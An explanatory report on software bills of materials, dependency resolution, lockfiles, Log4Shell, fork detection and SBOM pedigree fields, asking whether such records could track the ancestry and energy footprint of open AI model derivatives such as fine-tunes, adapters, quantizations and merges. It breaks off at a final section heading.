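# Software bills of materials as a model for recording the ancestry and footprint of open AI models

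## What are software bills of materials and open model hubs?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and the relationships between them. An open model hub is a public site where people upload and download trained AI models. Both exist because people reuse each other's work. Programmers assemble most software from code others wrote, and many people who publish AI models make them by modifying someone else's. Software has established ways to record what went into a product. Model hubs have weaker ones, and recent work has tried to adapt SBOMs to models.

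### Packages, dependencies and forks

Few programmers write a whole program themselves. For routine jobs, such as opening an image file, they use packages, which are bundles of code with a name and a version number. A package registry is a public store of packages. JavaScript programmers mostly use the npm registry, and Python programmers use PyPI. The programmer lists the packages a program needs, and an installation tool fetches them.

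A dependency is a package that a program needs. For example, a photo editor may use a package to open image files, and that package may use another to decompress data. The image package is a direct dependency of the editor because the editor's programmers chose it. The decompression package is a transitive dependency because the editor uses it only through the image package. The editor's programmers may never have heard of the decompression package, but a security hole in it may also affect the editor. A dependency graph links each component to the components it needs.

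Code also spreads by copying. A fork is a copy of a project that somebody develops separately from the original. If the editor's programmers dislike how the image package handles colour, they can copy its code, rewrite that part and use their own version. The fork can run without the original, so it doesn't depend on the original the way a program depends on a package it uses.

### What an SBOM contains

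In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and seventeen partner agencies updated their baseline for SBOMs. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) describes an SBOM as "a nested inventory, a list of ingredients". A shortened entry for the decompression package, with invented names, might look like this:

```
Component:     example-unzip 2.4.1
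Producer:      Example Unzip Project
Identifier:    pkg:npm/example-unzip@2.4.1
Licence:       MIT
Relationship:  example-image 3.0 depends on example-unzip 2.4.1
```

The identifier follows a standard pattern, so a computer can look the package up in a database of known security holes. MIT is a common licence that allows almost any use. A full entry also has a hash, a short string computed from the component's file. If anyone alters the file, the hash no longer matches. The SBOM also records details such as who compiled it, when, and with which tool.

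The relationship line turns the list of components into a graph. CISA defines a dependency relationship as one in which "one component is necessary for the operation of the other". A link that records that one component contains or needs another is an inclusion relationship. CISA asks for every component, including transitive dependencies, because when a security hole is reported, the owner of the photo editor should be able to search the SBOM for the faulty package and, if it isn't there, conclude that the editor isn't affected.

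The two dominant formats for software bills of materials, SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) and CycloneDX, are both published international standards. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format that software can process.

### Weights, hubs and model cards

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model does its task well, and they store nearly everything the model has learned. The program that runs the weights is short by comparison, and many models can share it. A model is called open-weight if its developer lets the public download the weights.

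Qwen3.6-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2026, is a typical open model. The "27B" stands for 27 billion weights. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, gives the download size as 55.6 gigabytes, or about two bytes per weight. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that it had released more than 460 open Qwen models and that other people had made over 300,000 more from them.

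Most of this traffic runs through Hugging Face, the largest model hub, which held 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026). Each model has its own folder of files, including a model card that documents it. *Model Cards*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation, describes the card as a text file with a block of metadata at the top. The text tells human readers about matters such as intended uses and known biases. The machine-readable metadata has fields for the licence, the training datasets and `base_model`, where the uploader can name the model or models that this one came from.

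Model cards and SBOMs overlap but have different purposes. According to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), a model card mainly documents how a model behaves and what it is for, while a bill of materials describes the model's supply chain in machine-readable form. An SBOM that also covers models, datasets and training is called an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, which published guidance on the subject in May 2026, call it an "SBOM for AI".

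### Four ways to make one model from another

A derivative is a model made from one or more existing models. The model it directly came from is its base model, which may itself be a derivative. Under the working definition in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a model is derived if it was made by changing another model's weights through further training, quantization or merging. Borrowing only the other model's code or architecture doesn't make it a derivative.

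There are four common kinds of derivative, and all of them take far less computing than training a model from scratch. This computing is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI training. In a worked scenario, *Position* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026) assumes 7.7 million GPU-hours for the original training of Meta's Llama 3 models and between 1 and 500 for a derivative. These assumptions give a fair idea of the gap. Even at the top of the range, the derivative takes about one fifteen-thousandth as many GPU-hours as the original.

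**Fine-tuning** means training a model further on new data, usually to make it better at a narrower job. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes how the network company Cisco trained a one-billion-weight IBM model for cybersecurity work. A full fine-tune can change any of the weights and produces a complete new model as large as the old one. Full fine-tuning is at the 500-hour end of the range, though a small model needs far less.

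An **adapter** is a small set of extra weights added to an existing model. Its maker freezes the original model and trains only the addition, most often with a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Bad Theory Labs' *BTL-3*, for example, adapts Qwen3.6-27B for programming. Another adapter for the same model, Extr's downloadable *qwen36-blueprint-lora-gguf*, has 79.7 million weights, about 0.3 percent as many as the model it modifies, and works only when Qwen3.6-27B is loaded too. Training *Tiny Pickle v3 Coder*, an adapter for a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, took ten hours on a single data-centre GPU, according to its maker.

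The line between adapters and fine-tunes can blur, because a maker can train with LoRA and then fold the extra weights into the original, which gives a complete model again. Merge AI Lab's *Merge-27B-MTP-Reasoning-v1* came out of LoRA training on one AMD graphics chip, and it runs without a separate copy of its base. (It is not a merge, in spite of its name. "Merge" is the name of the company.)

**Quantization** stores each weight with fewer bits, which lets a model use less memory and run on cheaper machines but lowers its quality somewhat. Willison ran a 16.8-gigabyte copy of Qwen3.6-27B, which has roughly five bits per weight, compared with sixteen in the original. Hugging Face lists 288 quantized models under Qwen3.6-27B. Volunteers make many of these copies. One volunteer, mradermacher, offers 23 sizes in *Qwen3.6-27B-i1-GGUF*, from 22.2 gigabytes down to 7.2, the last labeled "for the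 desperate". Simple quantization involves no training, and one machine can usually finish it in minutes or hours. After quantizing Qwen3.6-27B, the company Mirai trained it further to recover lost quality, which took more computing.

A **merge** combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. The models must match in structure, so they are usually related. *Qwen3.6 27B Isometry Terse* (Maldevide, 2026) is a merge built on Qwen3.6-27B that writes shorter reasoning than the original. Merging is mostly arithmetic on files, so it needs no training data and often no GPU. Downloading the parent models can take longer than combining them.

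### An example with five models

People stack these steps. For example, Merge AI Lab started from a version of Qwen3.6-27B that another company, Unsloth, had repackaged, and users can download a quantized copy of the resulting model. A made-up family of five models can show how this stacking affects the record.

A laboratory trains model A from scratch. One person fine-tunes A on medical texts and publishes B. Another fine-tunes A on computer code and publishes C. A third person merges B with C to get D. A fourth wants to run D on a laptop, so they quantize it and publish E.

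A graph of this ancestry has a dot for each model and an arrow from each model to every model it directly came from. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) also draws its arrows from child to parent. In our example, B and C each point to A, D points to both B and C, and E points to D. The arrows never form a loop, since no model can be its own ancestor. The graph isn't a simple family tree, because D has two parents and they share a parent. Two routes lead from E to A, one through B and the other through C.

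Each arrow is a derivation relationship, which records that somebody made one model by changing another. A model's lineage is the whole network of its ancestors. E's lineage contains D, B, C and A, but a correct model card for E only has to name D. To learn that E descends from A, a reader has to open D's card, then B's or C's, and every card along the way has to be filled in.

### Who wants a lineage record

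The cards are often not filled in. *modelDNA* (2026) describes the hub's record of which models were fine-tuned from which others as "almost entirely on the honor system", and cites a measurement in which more than 60 percent of models had no documented parent. Several groups want a better record.

Security teams want to trace flaws from a parent model to its descendants. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points to evidence that hostile prompts designed against a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed against unrelated models. Companies that pay an outside firm to fine-tune a model want to check that the firm started from the model they specified. Licensors want to know who has built on their weights, and the people who build on them need to know whose terms apply. Regulators want documents they can inspect,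 and from December 2027 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to supply an SBOM for products with digital elements.

*Hugging Carbon* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.2 percent of the models on Hugging Face disclose any environmental footprint. Researchers who count emissions therefore have to estimate the rest, and if they mistake a fine-tune for a model trained from scratch, their estimate could be too high by a factor of thousands.

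Raza and colleagues, of the Vector Institute in Toronto, propose attaching environmental reports to a model's lineage. Under their scheme, Data and Impact Accounting, a model card would list the base models, the hardware, the training time, the carbon intensity of the local electricity grid and an estimate of the water used. Public dashboards would then total the reports for whole families of models. Reporting would be voluntary, and rough estimates would be acceptable.

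Footprints are hard to total when models are built from one another. Suppose the card for each of the five models in the example lists the footprint of everything that went into that model. A's training, by far the largest item, then appears on all five cards, and a dashboard that adds them up counts it five times. If each card lists only the model's own last step, the total is correct, but E's card lists a few minutes of quantization and omits the millions of GPU-hours that may have gone into A. Reporting both figures separately requires a record that E came from D, that D came from B and C, and that both of those came from A. Software developers have years of practice at recording what a product contains. It is an open question whether the software bill of materials can also record what a model descends from, and whether that record could include energy, carbon and water figures without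 counting A more than once.

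## How do package registries and SBOMs record indirect dependencies?

Software has a good record of indirect dependencies mainly because installation tools have to identify them. Before fetching anything, a tool must find every package the program needs, directly or indirectly, and choose exact versions. Many SBOMs are little more than a reformatted copy of the resulting list.

### From version ranges to a lockfile

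A version number such as 2.4.1 has three parts. Under a common convention called semantic versioning, a developer raises the first number when a release may break programs that use the package, the second when it adds features, and the third when it only fixes bugs. This lets programmers accept small updates in advance. They list the packages they chose in a file called a manifest, usually with a range of acceptable versions for each. In npm's notation, `^2.3.0` means version 2.3.0 or any later version below 3.0.0.

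Suppose the photo editor uses one package to open image files and another to export them, and both of those need the decompression package:

```
photo-editor 1.0.0     needs  example-image   ^3.0.0
photo-editor 1.0.0     needs  example-export  ^1.2.0
example-image 3.0.0    needs  example-unzip   ^2.3.0
example-export 1.2.4   needs  example-unzip   ^2.4.0
```

Only the first two lines come from the editor's own manifest. The other two come from the manifests of the packages it uses.

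The installation tool's resolver turns the ranges into exact versions. It picks the newest version of `example-image` that fits, reads that version's manifest, finds that it needs `example-unzip`, and continues until no requirements remain. Suppose the registry has four versions of `example-unzip`: 2.3.6, 2.4.0, 2.4.1 and 3.0.0. The image package accepts any of the first three, but the export package accepts only 2.4.0 or 2.4.1. The resolver picks 2.4.1, the newest version that both accept, and the two packages share one copy.

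If the export package required `^3.0.0` instead, no version would suit both packages, so npm would install two copies, 2.4.1 and 3.0.0. Maven, a common installation tool for Java, keeps only one version of each package, normally the one nearest the top of the graph. CISA asks SBOM authors to list each copy separately, which makes sense because a security hole may affect only one of them.

The resolver's answer can change overnight. If somebody publishes `example-unzip` 2.4.2 tomorrow, anyone who installs the editor afterwards may get a slightly different program. A lockfile prevents this. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describe lockfiles as files that pin every dependency, direct or transitive, to the exact version the resolver chose. The lockfiles of npm also hold a hash for each package from the registry, which the tool checks before installing it. Shortened, and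 with invented hashes, the editor's lockfile would contain this:

```
example-image    3.0.0   sha512-9fKc...   needs example-unzip
example-export   1.2.4   sha512-Tq0x...   needs example-unzip
example-unzip    2.4.1   sha512-b7Lm...
```

To list everything the editor uses, a program walks this graph, starting at the editor. It follows each link to a package, adds that package to the list, and then follows that package's own links, skipping any package already listed. In this example it reaches `example-unzip` through both the image package and the export package, but lists it once, with two relationship lines. In the five-model family, D likewise reaches A through both B and C, and a walk that skips models it has already visited would count A's training once.

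When someone finds a vulnerability in `example-unzip`, a security team can follow the links backwards from that package to find every program that uses it.

Package managers produce these records as a by-product of installation. If the lockfile named the wrong package, the editor would probably fail to run and somebody would notice, but a fully fine-tuned model runs just as well when its `base_model` field is empty.

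### Graphs of whole registries

A lockfile covers one project, so it can't show which other projects use a package. Google's Open Source Insights (deps.dev) computes dependency graphs for the packages in public registries. An analyst can use it to find the packages that depend on a faulty one.

GitHub, the largest site for hosting open-source code, builds a dependency graph for each project from its manifests and lockfiles, plus any dependencies that the project's own tools submit (Bhuiyan, Besbes et al., *Beyond Compliance*, 2026). The graph includes versions, licences and known security holes, and for some languages the path to each transitive dependency. Anyone can export it as an SBOM in the SPDX format, unless the project's owner has turned the graph off.

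When GitHub's dependency graph has no version for a direct dependency, it lists that dependency but omits everything beneath it. Bhuiyan and colleagues noticed this because every transitive dependency in GitHub's SBOMs had a version number, which seemed suspiciously complete. The ones without versions had been left out. A model card that names no parent likewise leaves the model's earlier ancestors out of the record.

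Bhuiyan and colleagues collected GitHub's SBOMs for 10,000 popular projects, 1,000 in each of ten languages. The average JavaScript project had 1,143 dependencies, more than 1,024 of them indirect, so its programmers had directly chosen only about a tenth of them. Rust projects averaged 558 dependencies, C projects 87 and Swift projects 77. These figures count only what GitHub listed, but the JavaScript figure is probably close, because GitHub's lists for that language did well when the researchers checked them against real dependency data.

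### Log4Shell

The best-known test of these records was Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free Java package that programs use to log their activity. The flaw became public on 9 December 2021. It let attackers run code on other people's machines through a feature that many versions of Log4j switched on by default. Many organisations did not know whether they used Log4j, because it often came as a dependency of other software.

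Google (2021) used Open Source Insights to survey every version of every package in Maven Central, the main Java registry. By 16 December it had found 35,863 packages with at least one version that depended on the affected Log4j code, more than 8 percent of the registry. The median security advisory for Maven Central affects less than 0.1 percent. About 7,000 of the packages used Log4j directly, and the other 29,000 or so, four in five, depended on it through another package. The flaw was most often five levels down the dependency chain, and in some cases nine.

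The official description of the flaw first named two parts of Log4j, but later only `log4j-core`. When Google counted that part alone, the total fell to just over 17,000 packages, about 4 percent of the registry. The direct and indirect shares and the depths above come from the larger count.

Repairs took longer when Log4j was deep in a program's dependencies, because packages had to adopt the fix one at a time. If a program is five levels above Log4j, the package directly above Log4j has to release a version that uses the repaired code, then the next package has to adopt that release, and so on up to the program. One slow or absent maintainer can block the fix for everyone higher up.

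Java developers' habits made this worse. Google explains that they commonly name one exact version of each dependency, which Maven uses unless another version appears earlier in the graph. Somebody therefore usually has to edit a manifest at each level to spread a fix. In npm, where developers more often give open version ranges, the next installation can pick up a fix without any edits, but it can just as easily pick up a new bug.

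Maven's rule allows a shortcut. The owner of the top-level program can add the repaired Log4j to their own manifest, and Maven will then use that version instead of the older one further down. But the owner has to know that their program includes Log4j, which is a reason to have a complete SBOM.

Within a week of the disclosure, maintainers had fixed 4,620 of the packages in the larger count, about 13 percent. Google called this a massive effort but expected the rest to take years. Across all earlier critical advisories for Maven packages, maintainers had fixed fewer than half of the affected packages.

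### What governments ask for

The US Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), the US government's first baseline for SBOMs, came out five months before Log4Shell. The department wanted SBOMs to list all transitive dependencies, but it accepted a list of the top-level ones as a minimum because suppliers often couldn't get deeper information from their own suppliers. Each entry still had to have enough detail for a reader to look up the rest. SBOMs that listed only top-level dependencies would have named Log4j for about a fifth of the packages in Google's larger count.

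The July 2026 version drops the concession and calls for every component, however deep. It also has 17 data fields, up from seven in the 2021 version. The table groups them by purpose.

| Purpose | Fields in the 2021 version | Fields added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the component | Producer (then called the supplier), name, version, other identifiers | None |
| Checking the component's file | None | Hash, hash algorithm |
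| Terms of use | None | Licence |
| Place in the graph | Dependency relationship | None |
| Describing the SBOM itself | Author, date and time | Author's signature, SBOM version, format name, format version, tool name, tool version, generation context |

The generation context records whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the build, the step that turns source code into a program that runs. This matters because the build can bring in a slightly different version of a component from the one the source code suggested. The 2021 version recommended hashes and licences without requiring them for the minimum. (The 2026 version also has advice about copied code, which it suggests recording as a fork.)

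In 2021 the US Department of Commerce told SBOM authors to distinguish a component that has no dependencies from one whose dependencies they hadn't established. Readers were to assume that the list was incomplete unless the author said otherwise. CISA now also wants authors to state whether an empty field means that they don't know the information or are withholding it. A buyer may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data.

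Under the 2021 default, a component's absence from an SBOM proved very little, and the department warned that an organisation needed a complete or nearly complete dependency graph to "prove the negative". Under the 2026 rules, a reader should be able to treat that absence as evidence that the software doesn't contain the component. CISA also dropped an earlier request that readers tolerate occasional mistakes, on the grounds that they "can expect SBOM data to be accurate".

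### How accurate are SBOMs?

Recent studies give little support for that expectation. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six SBOM generators on 3,287 projects, written mainly in C or C++, Java or Python. It measured agreement between each pair of generators by dividing the number of matching packages by the length of the longer list. If one tool lists 100 packages, another lists 40 and 30 match, the agreement is 30 percent. Agreement averaged 7.8 percent for C and C++, 12.8 percent for Java and 10.1 percent for Python.

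Pairings with ScanCode, one of the six tools, lower the average because it found no real dependencies in a hand-checked sample. The best pair reached 64 percent agreement on Java projects, but GitHub's generator and cdxgen, two of the stronger tools, agreed on only a third of packages in Python. When the researchers repeated the comparison a year later with newer versions, the tools agreed no better. On average, a tool's new version agreed with its old one on only about half the packages, so a company that updates its generator may find that its new SBOMs don't match its old ones.

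Disagreement between generators doesn't show which one is wrong, so Bhuiyan and colleagues worked out the real dependencies of 600 projects, 200 in each of three languages, using each language's own tools or lockfiles. The table shows each generator's recall, the share of a project's real dependencies that it listed, averaged across projects.

| Generator | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
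| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4% | 98.4% | 80.3% |
| GitHub | 57.3% | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.0% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 54.9% | 26.5% |

No tool is best everywhere. The JavaScript sample was favourable because it included only projects with lockfiles. Longer lists weren't necessarily better. GitHub listed more Python components than Microsoft's tool, but fewer of them were real.

Wang and colleagues checked 100 Python projects by hand, and the tools mostly scored lower than in the other study. GitHub's generator again found 58 percent of the dependencies, though it produced usable SBOMs for only 36 of the projects. Microsoft's tool found 24 percent, against 66 percent in the other study. The studies used different versions of the tools, and their reference lists defined dependencies differently. One team listed what the project files and code mentioned, while the other installed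 each project and listed the packages that were installed.

To look for the causes, Prado and colleagues ran three SBOM generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They first made a fresh lockfile for each project, then checked how much of it each SBOM covered. In Rust, Syft covered everything, cdxgen 99 percent and Trivy 84 percent. In JavaScript, cdxgen also covered 99 percent, but Syft covered 44 percent and Trivy 33 percent.

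Most of the JavaScript gap comes from development dependencies, the packages that programmers use to write and test a program but don't ship with it. For one npm project, Syft listed all 2,249 of the packages that ship and none of the 4,930 development packages. For a project that used Yarn, another installation tool, it listed both kinds in full. A reader who only cares about the finished program doesn't need a list of these tools, but attackers have used them to get into other people's software. Prado and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the SPDX and CycloneDX standards, which specify how to write down a dependency but don't define precisely which dependencies to list.

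Other causes are errors in the tools. Trivy also tries to leave out development packages, but in some projects it removed the package and kept its dependencies. In one case it listed a leftover package as a direct dependency of the main program, as if the programmers had chosen it. The tested version of cdxgen, 12.0.0, skipped any lockfile in a folder called `examples`. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) describes similar differences in which folders tools scan.

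The worst failures came when Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles. Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs without any warning. For JavaScript, cdxgen tried to install the project and rebuild the dependency list, but for Rust it read only the manifest, and its coverage fell to 3.2 percent. This situation is realistic because library developers often leave lockfiles out of the code they publish.

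A tool can also find the right package but record it in a form that is hard to use. One project in the same study used the package `@hot-loader/react-dom` under the alias `react-dom`. Syft recorded the real name, but the other two tools recorded the alias, which is also the name of a different, far more popular package. Records without version numbers are also hard to use. When Bhuiyan and colleagues searched a vulnerability database for version 77.0.3 of the Python package `setuptools`, they got two results. Without the version number, they got six and could not tell which applied.

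Together, differences like these can produce very different scan results. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which nine scanners examined the same application and reported from 17 to 332 vulnerable dependencies.

The newer fields are often missing too. Of the three generators that Prado and colleagues tested, only cdxgen recorded hashes or the generation context, and none recorded who had produced each component, although that field has been in the baseline since 2021. The tests checked only whether a field was filled in, so even the recorded values may be wrong.

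### When a component isn't on the list

A program may contain a faulty package even if its SBOM doesn't list it. As a rough example, suppose a company has 1,000 Java programs, 100 of which contain the package. If the company uses GitHub's SBOMs, and the chance that an affected program's SBOM lists the package equals GitHub's average recall for Java, a search finds 38 of the affected programs and misses 62. Those 62 make up 6.4 percent of the 962 programs that look safe. The missing entry therefore lowers the chance that a program is affected only from 10 percent to 6.4 percent.

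With the Microsoft tool's recall of 98.4 percent, the search would miss one or two affected programs, and the chance that a program without the entry is affected would fall to about 0.2 percent, low enough to act on the result in most cases. The reliability of the same SBOM search can therefore range from almost none to near certainty, depending on the tool and the programming language.

The calculation probably overstates how complete GitHub's dependency records are. GitHub drops everything beneath a dependency without a version, so a package deep in the graph is more likely to be missing than one near the top, and Log4j was usually deep in the graph.

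A reader who relies on a component's absence from an SBOM needs to know how the author made the list. This includes the tool's name and version, whether the project had a lockfile, and whether the author meant to include development packages, though neither standard has a settled way to record the last of these. Prado and colleagues want every SBOM to mark which kind each component is and how the tool found it. Until that happens, the safer rule seems to be the 2021 default, which treats a list as incomplete unless its author states that it is complete. For important software, CISA suggests also using tools that examine the finished program for components the SBOM doesn't list.

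Even a perfect copy of the lockfile omits anything added without an installation tool. *Software Dark Matter* cites measurements showing that many popular software images (ready-to-run bundles of programs) contain manually installed software that common generators miss. Programmers also copy packages into their projects by hand. To detect these copies, cdxgen looks for file names that contain a package name and version, such as `jquery-3.2.1`. It gives such a match a confidence of 0.25, compared with 1.0 for a lockfile entry. This method fails if the programmer renames the file or copies only part of it.

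## How do software records handle forks and copied code?

Software has no equivalent of a lockfile for recording ancestry, because a fork runs without the original project and installation tools don't have to locate the original. Records of descent are mostly a side effect of how programmers store their code, and some ways of copying the code lose them.

### What Git history preserves

Most programmers keep their code in Git, a program that stores a project's history as a chain of commits. A commit is a snapshot of the project's files with an author, a date, a message and the identifier of the commit before it. Git computes a commit's identifier by hashing all of this, so the identifier depends on the commit's whole history. Two projects that share a commit therefore also share every commit that led up to it.

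A project stored this way is a repository, and Git's `clone` command copies a repository with its history. Suppose the photo editor's programmers clone the image package to rewrite its colour handling. With invented identifiers, the two histories might look like this:

```
example-image   a1f3 -- b27c -- c90e -- d418 (security fix)
                          \
editor-image               e6b2 -- f05d (new colour code)
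```

Both repositories contain commits a1f3 and b27c, so anyone who can read both can see that the projects are related, where they split, and that the fork lacks the security fix, d418. The shared commits alone don't show which project is the original, since Git treats both branches alike.

A commit can also have two or more parents, which is how Git records that somebody combined lines of work. In the five-model family, D would be a commit with two parents.

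All of this is lost if people copy the files without the history. If the editor's programmers download the image package and upload it as a new project, the first commit will contain the whole package, as if they had written it in a day. If they paste it into a folder of the photo editor, Git records only that somebody added some files.

### The "forked from" label

Code hosting sites such as GitHub and GitLab have a fork button, which copies a repository and labels the copy with the name of its parent. For a fork of a fork, GitHub also names the first repository in the chain. The label names at most one parent, so it can't show that a project combines two others.

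The label also depends on somebody having pressed the fork button on GitHub. *Forking Without Clicking* (Pietri, Rousseau and Zacchiroli, 2020) gives the example of Linux, whose developers mostly work outside GitHub and copy the code with `git clone`. GitHub holds several full copies of the Linux history with no label connecting them to the main one. A project copied from GitLab to GitHub has no label either.

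Pietri and colleagues compared three signs of a fork across 41.4 million GitHub repositories to find out how many forks the label misses. The table shows how many repositories each sign linked to at least one other.

| Sign of a fork | Linked repositories | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's label | 18.5 million | 44.7% |
| A shared commit | 20.1 million | 48.4% |
| An identical full set of files at some point in both histories | 25.3 million | 61.1% |

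A researcher who relied on the label would therefore overlook between 1.6 million and 6.8 million repositories. The file comparison can catch a project that somebody uploaded afresh, provided they started from an unmodified copy. It is also looser, because two unrelated projects that began from the same template could match. Pietri and colleagues don't say which definition is best. They ignored matches between subfolders, because otherwise every project containing a copy of a popular library would count as a fork of that library. As a result, the comparison would still miss the image package pasted into the photo editor's folder.

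Shared commits can also put unrelated projects in the same family. If one project combines the histories of two others, all three are grouped together. The largest family that Pietri and colleagues found through shared commits was 17 times the size of the largest one they found through labels. They avoided this problem by grouping only repositories that all contain the same starting commit. Merged AI models could also join unrelated families, which would make it harder to total the footprint of each family.

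### Identifiers based on content

Software Heritage is a public archive of source code from more than 400 million projects, which it collects from hosting sites and package registries. It gives every file, folder and commit a Software Hash Identifier (SWHID), an international standard since 2025. A file's identifier is a hash of its contents, and a folder's identifier is a hash of the names and identifiers of everything in it. Commit identifiers work much as they do in Git. For example, a Git commit whose hash starts with 03d7712 has a SWHID that starts with `swh:1:rev:03d7712`.

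The package identifiers in most SBOMs, such as `pkg:npm/example-unzip@2.4.1`, depend on the package's name, which a fork usually changes. A Software Hash Identifier (SWHID) stays the same wherever the file is stored and whatever it is called. CISA lets SBOM authors add a SWHID to a component's entry but doesn't require it.

The archive stores each distinct item once. If a thousand forks contain the same commit, the archive keeps one copy and links each fork to it. To find a project's forks, a researcher picks one of its early commits and follows the links back to every project that contains it, whichever site hosts the project and whether or not it is labeled as a fork.

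This method finds only exact matches. Changing one character in a file changes the identifiers of that file and every folder above it, though untouched files in the same project still match. This suits code better than AI models, because a fork usually leaves many files unchanged, while a full fine-tune can change any of the weights.

### Security fixes that never reached the forks

QEMU is a free program that imitates computer hardware. PANDA, a tool for analysing how programs behave, began as a fork of QEMU and has been developed separately for over a decade, rarely taking in QEMU's changes. QEMU's programmers fixed a serious flaw, listed as CVE-2019-13164 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but PANDA's history doesn't include the fix. Standard databases don't flag the missing fix because they look for vulnerable commits only in the repository named in the vulnerability report,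 and PANDA's own later commits have identifiers that don't occur in QEMU.

Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025), in *Did You Forkget It?*, searched the whole Software Heritage archive for such cases. They took known flaws from OSV, a public database that records which commit introduced a flaw and which one fixed it. For each flaw, their program starts at the commit that introduced it and follows the archive's history forwards into every fork. It marks each later commit as vulnerable unless that commit's history includes the fix.

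The program started from 7,162 repositories and found 2.2 million forks with at least one apparently vulnerable commit that the original project didn't have. In 1.7 million of them, the latest version still seemed to lack a fix. These totals greatly overstate the real danger. Many of the forks are probably abandoned or personal copies, and only 1,364 had more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) and more than 10 forks of their own.

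The program also misses some fixes. When a fork's maintainer copies a single fix from the original project, Git creates a new commit with a new identifier, so the program may report the fix as missing. To catch these copies in a smaller sample, Lefeuvre and colleagues also compared hashes of the changes themselves, which stay the same when somebody copies a fix exactly.

For that sample they kept popular, active forks with severe flaws, and dropped any fork that lacked a file the fix had modified. They also removed flaws for which OSV pointed to the wrong commit or to a whole release. This left 195 combinations of a fork and a flaw, across 41 forks. One of the researchers then read the code for each combination. The fix was missing in 135 cases, or 69 percent, and in the other 60 the fork had an equivalent repair. Without the extra comparison of changes, the program would have been right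 only 41 percent of the time. The counts in the millions come from the version without that comparison.

More than half of the 195 cases came from two forks. Without those forks, the share of correct warnings fell to 60 percent. The researchers also didn't test whether an attacker could exploit the flaws. A maintainer of Sony's version of Linux for Xperia phones pointed out that flaws specific to x86 processors don't affect phones with ARM chips, even if the faulty code is present.

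Thirteen maintainers had replied by the time the researchers wrote up the results, and nine of them confirmed the problem. The Xperia team fixed its flaws within days, but most of those who replied lacked the people to keep up with the original project. With a better record of their code's ancestry, they would have learned about the flaw sooner, but someone would still have had to fix it.

Lefeuvre and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar findings. BlockScope (2023) compared the text of the code instead of its history, an approach that can also find pasted code. It examined 16 forks of two blockchain projects and found unpatched flaws in 13. The other study covered 608 stable branches, the older versions that projects keep maintaining, in 26 popular projects. In 80 percent of the pairings of a branch with a flaw, the branch had no fix. So fixes often fail to spread even within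 one project, where the same people usually control both versions.

### Fields for descent in SBOMs

Both main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have had ways to record descent for years. CycloneDX added a set of fields called pedigree in version 1.1, in March 2019. The CycloneDX names below come from version 1.7, which the standards body Ecma International adopted in December 2025. CycloneDX has announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026. The SPDX names come from *RelationshipType*, the list of links allowed in SPDX 3.0.1.

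| What the author wants to record | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What this component came from | `ancestors` | `descendantOf` |
| What others made from it | `descendants` | `ancestorOf` |
| A related component, when the exact relation may be unknown | `variants` | `hasVariant` |
| Individual changes | `commits` | `modifiedBy` (closest match) |
| Fixes applied to it | `patches` | `patchedBy` |
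| What it needs in order to run | `dependencies`, outside the pedigree | `dependsOn` |

The variant link is useful when two files are nearly identical and neither has a reliable date. An older SPDX definition, `relationshipType_variantOf`, limits the link to cases where it isn't clear which file came first. SPDX also has `copiedTo` for plain copies.

A CycloneDX entry for the photo editor's fork could look like this. The names and numbers are invented, and the layout follows the example in CycloneDX's *Pedigree*.

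```
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "editor-image",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      { "type": "library", "name": "example-image", "version": "3.0.0" }
    ],
    "patches": [
      { "type": "unofficial",
        "resolves": [{ "type": "enhancement", "id": "COLOUR-12" }] },
      { "type": "backport",
        "resolves": [{ "type": "security", "id": "CVE-2026-00000" }] }
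    ]
  }
}
```

The first patch is the programmers' own colour code. The second is a backport, a fix written for a newer version and applied to older code. A security team that hears about the flaw in `example-image` can find the fork through its ancestor and see that the fork already has the fix. In SPDX, the link to the original would be written as `editor-image 1.0.0 descendantOf example-image 3.0.0`.

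The photo editor's SBOM would separately record that the editor depends on `editor-image`. A program that follows only the dependency graph will miss `example-image`, so a search tool must also check the pedigree.

Each ancestor is a full component entry and can have its own pedigree, so an author can record a long chain of forks one step at a time. A component can also list several ancestors. In principle, either format could record that E came from D and that D came from both B and C.

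The difficulty is getting people to fill in the pedigree fields. Lockfiles don't record which package is a fork of which, so a tool that generates an SBOM from them can't fill in the pedigree. Someone has to write it by hand or reconstruct it from Git. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) also explicitly leaves out any mechanism for checking that an SBOM is accurate or complete.

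### How CISA dropped the requirement

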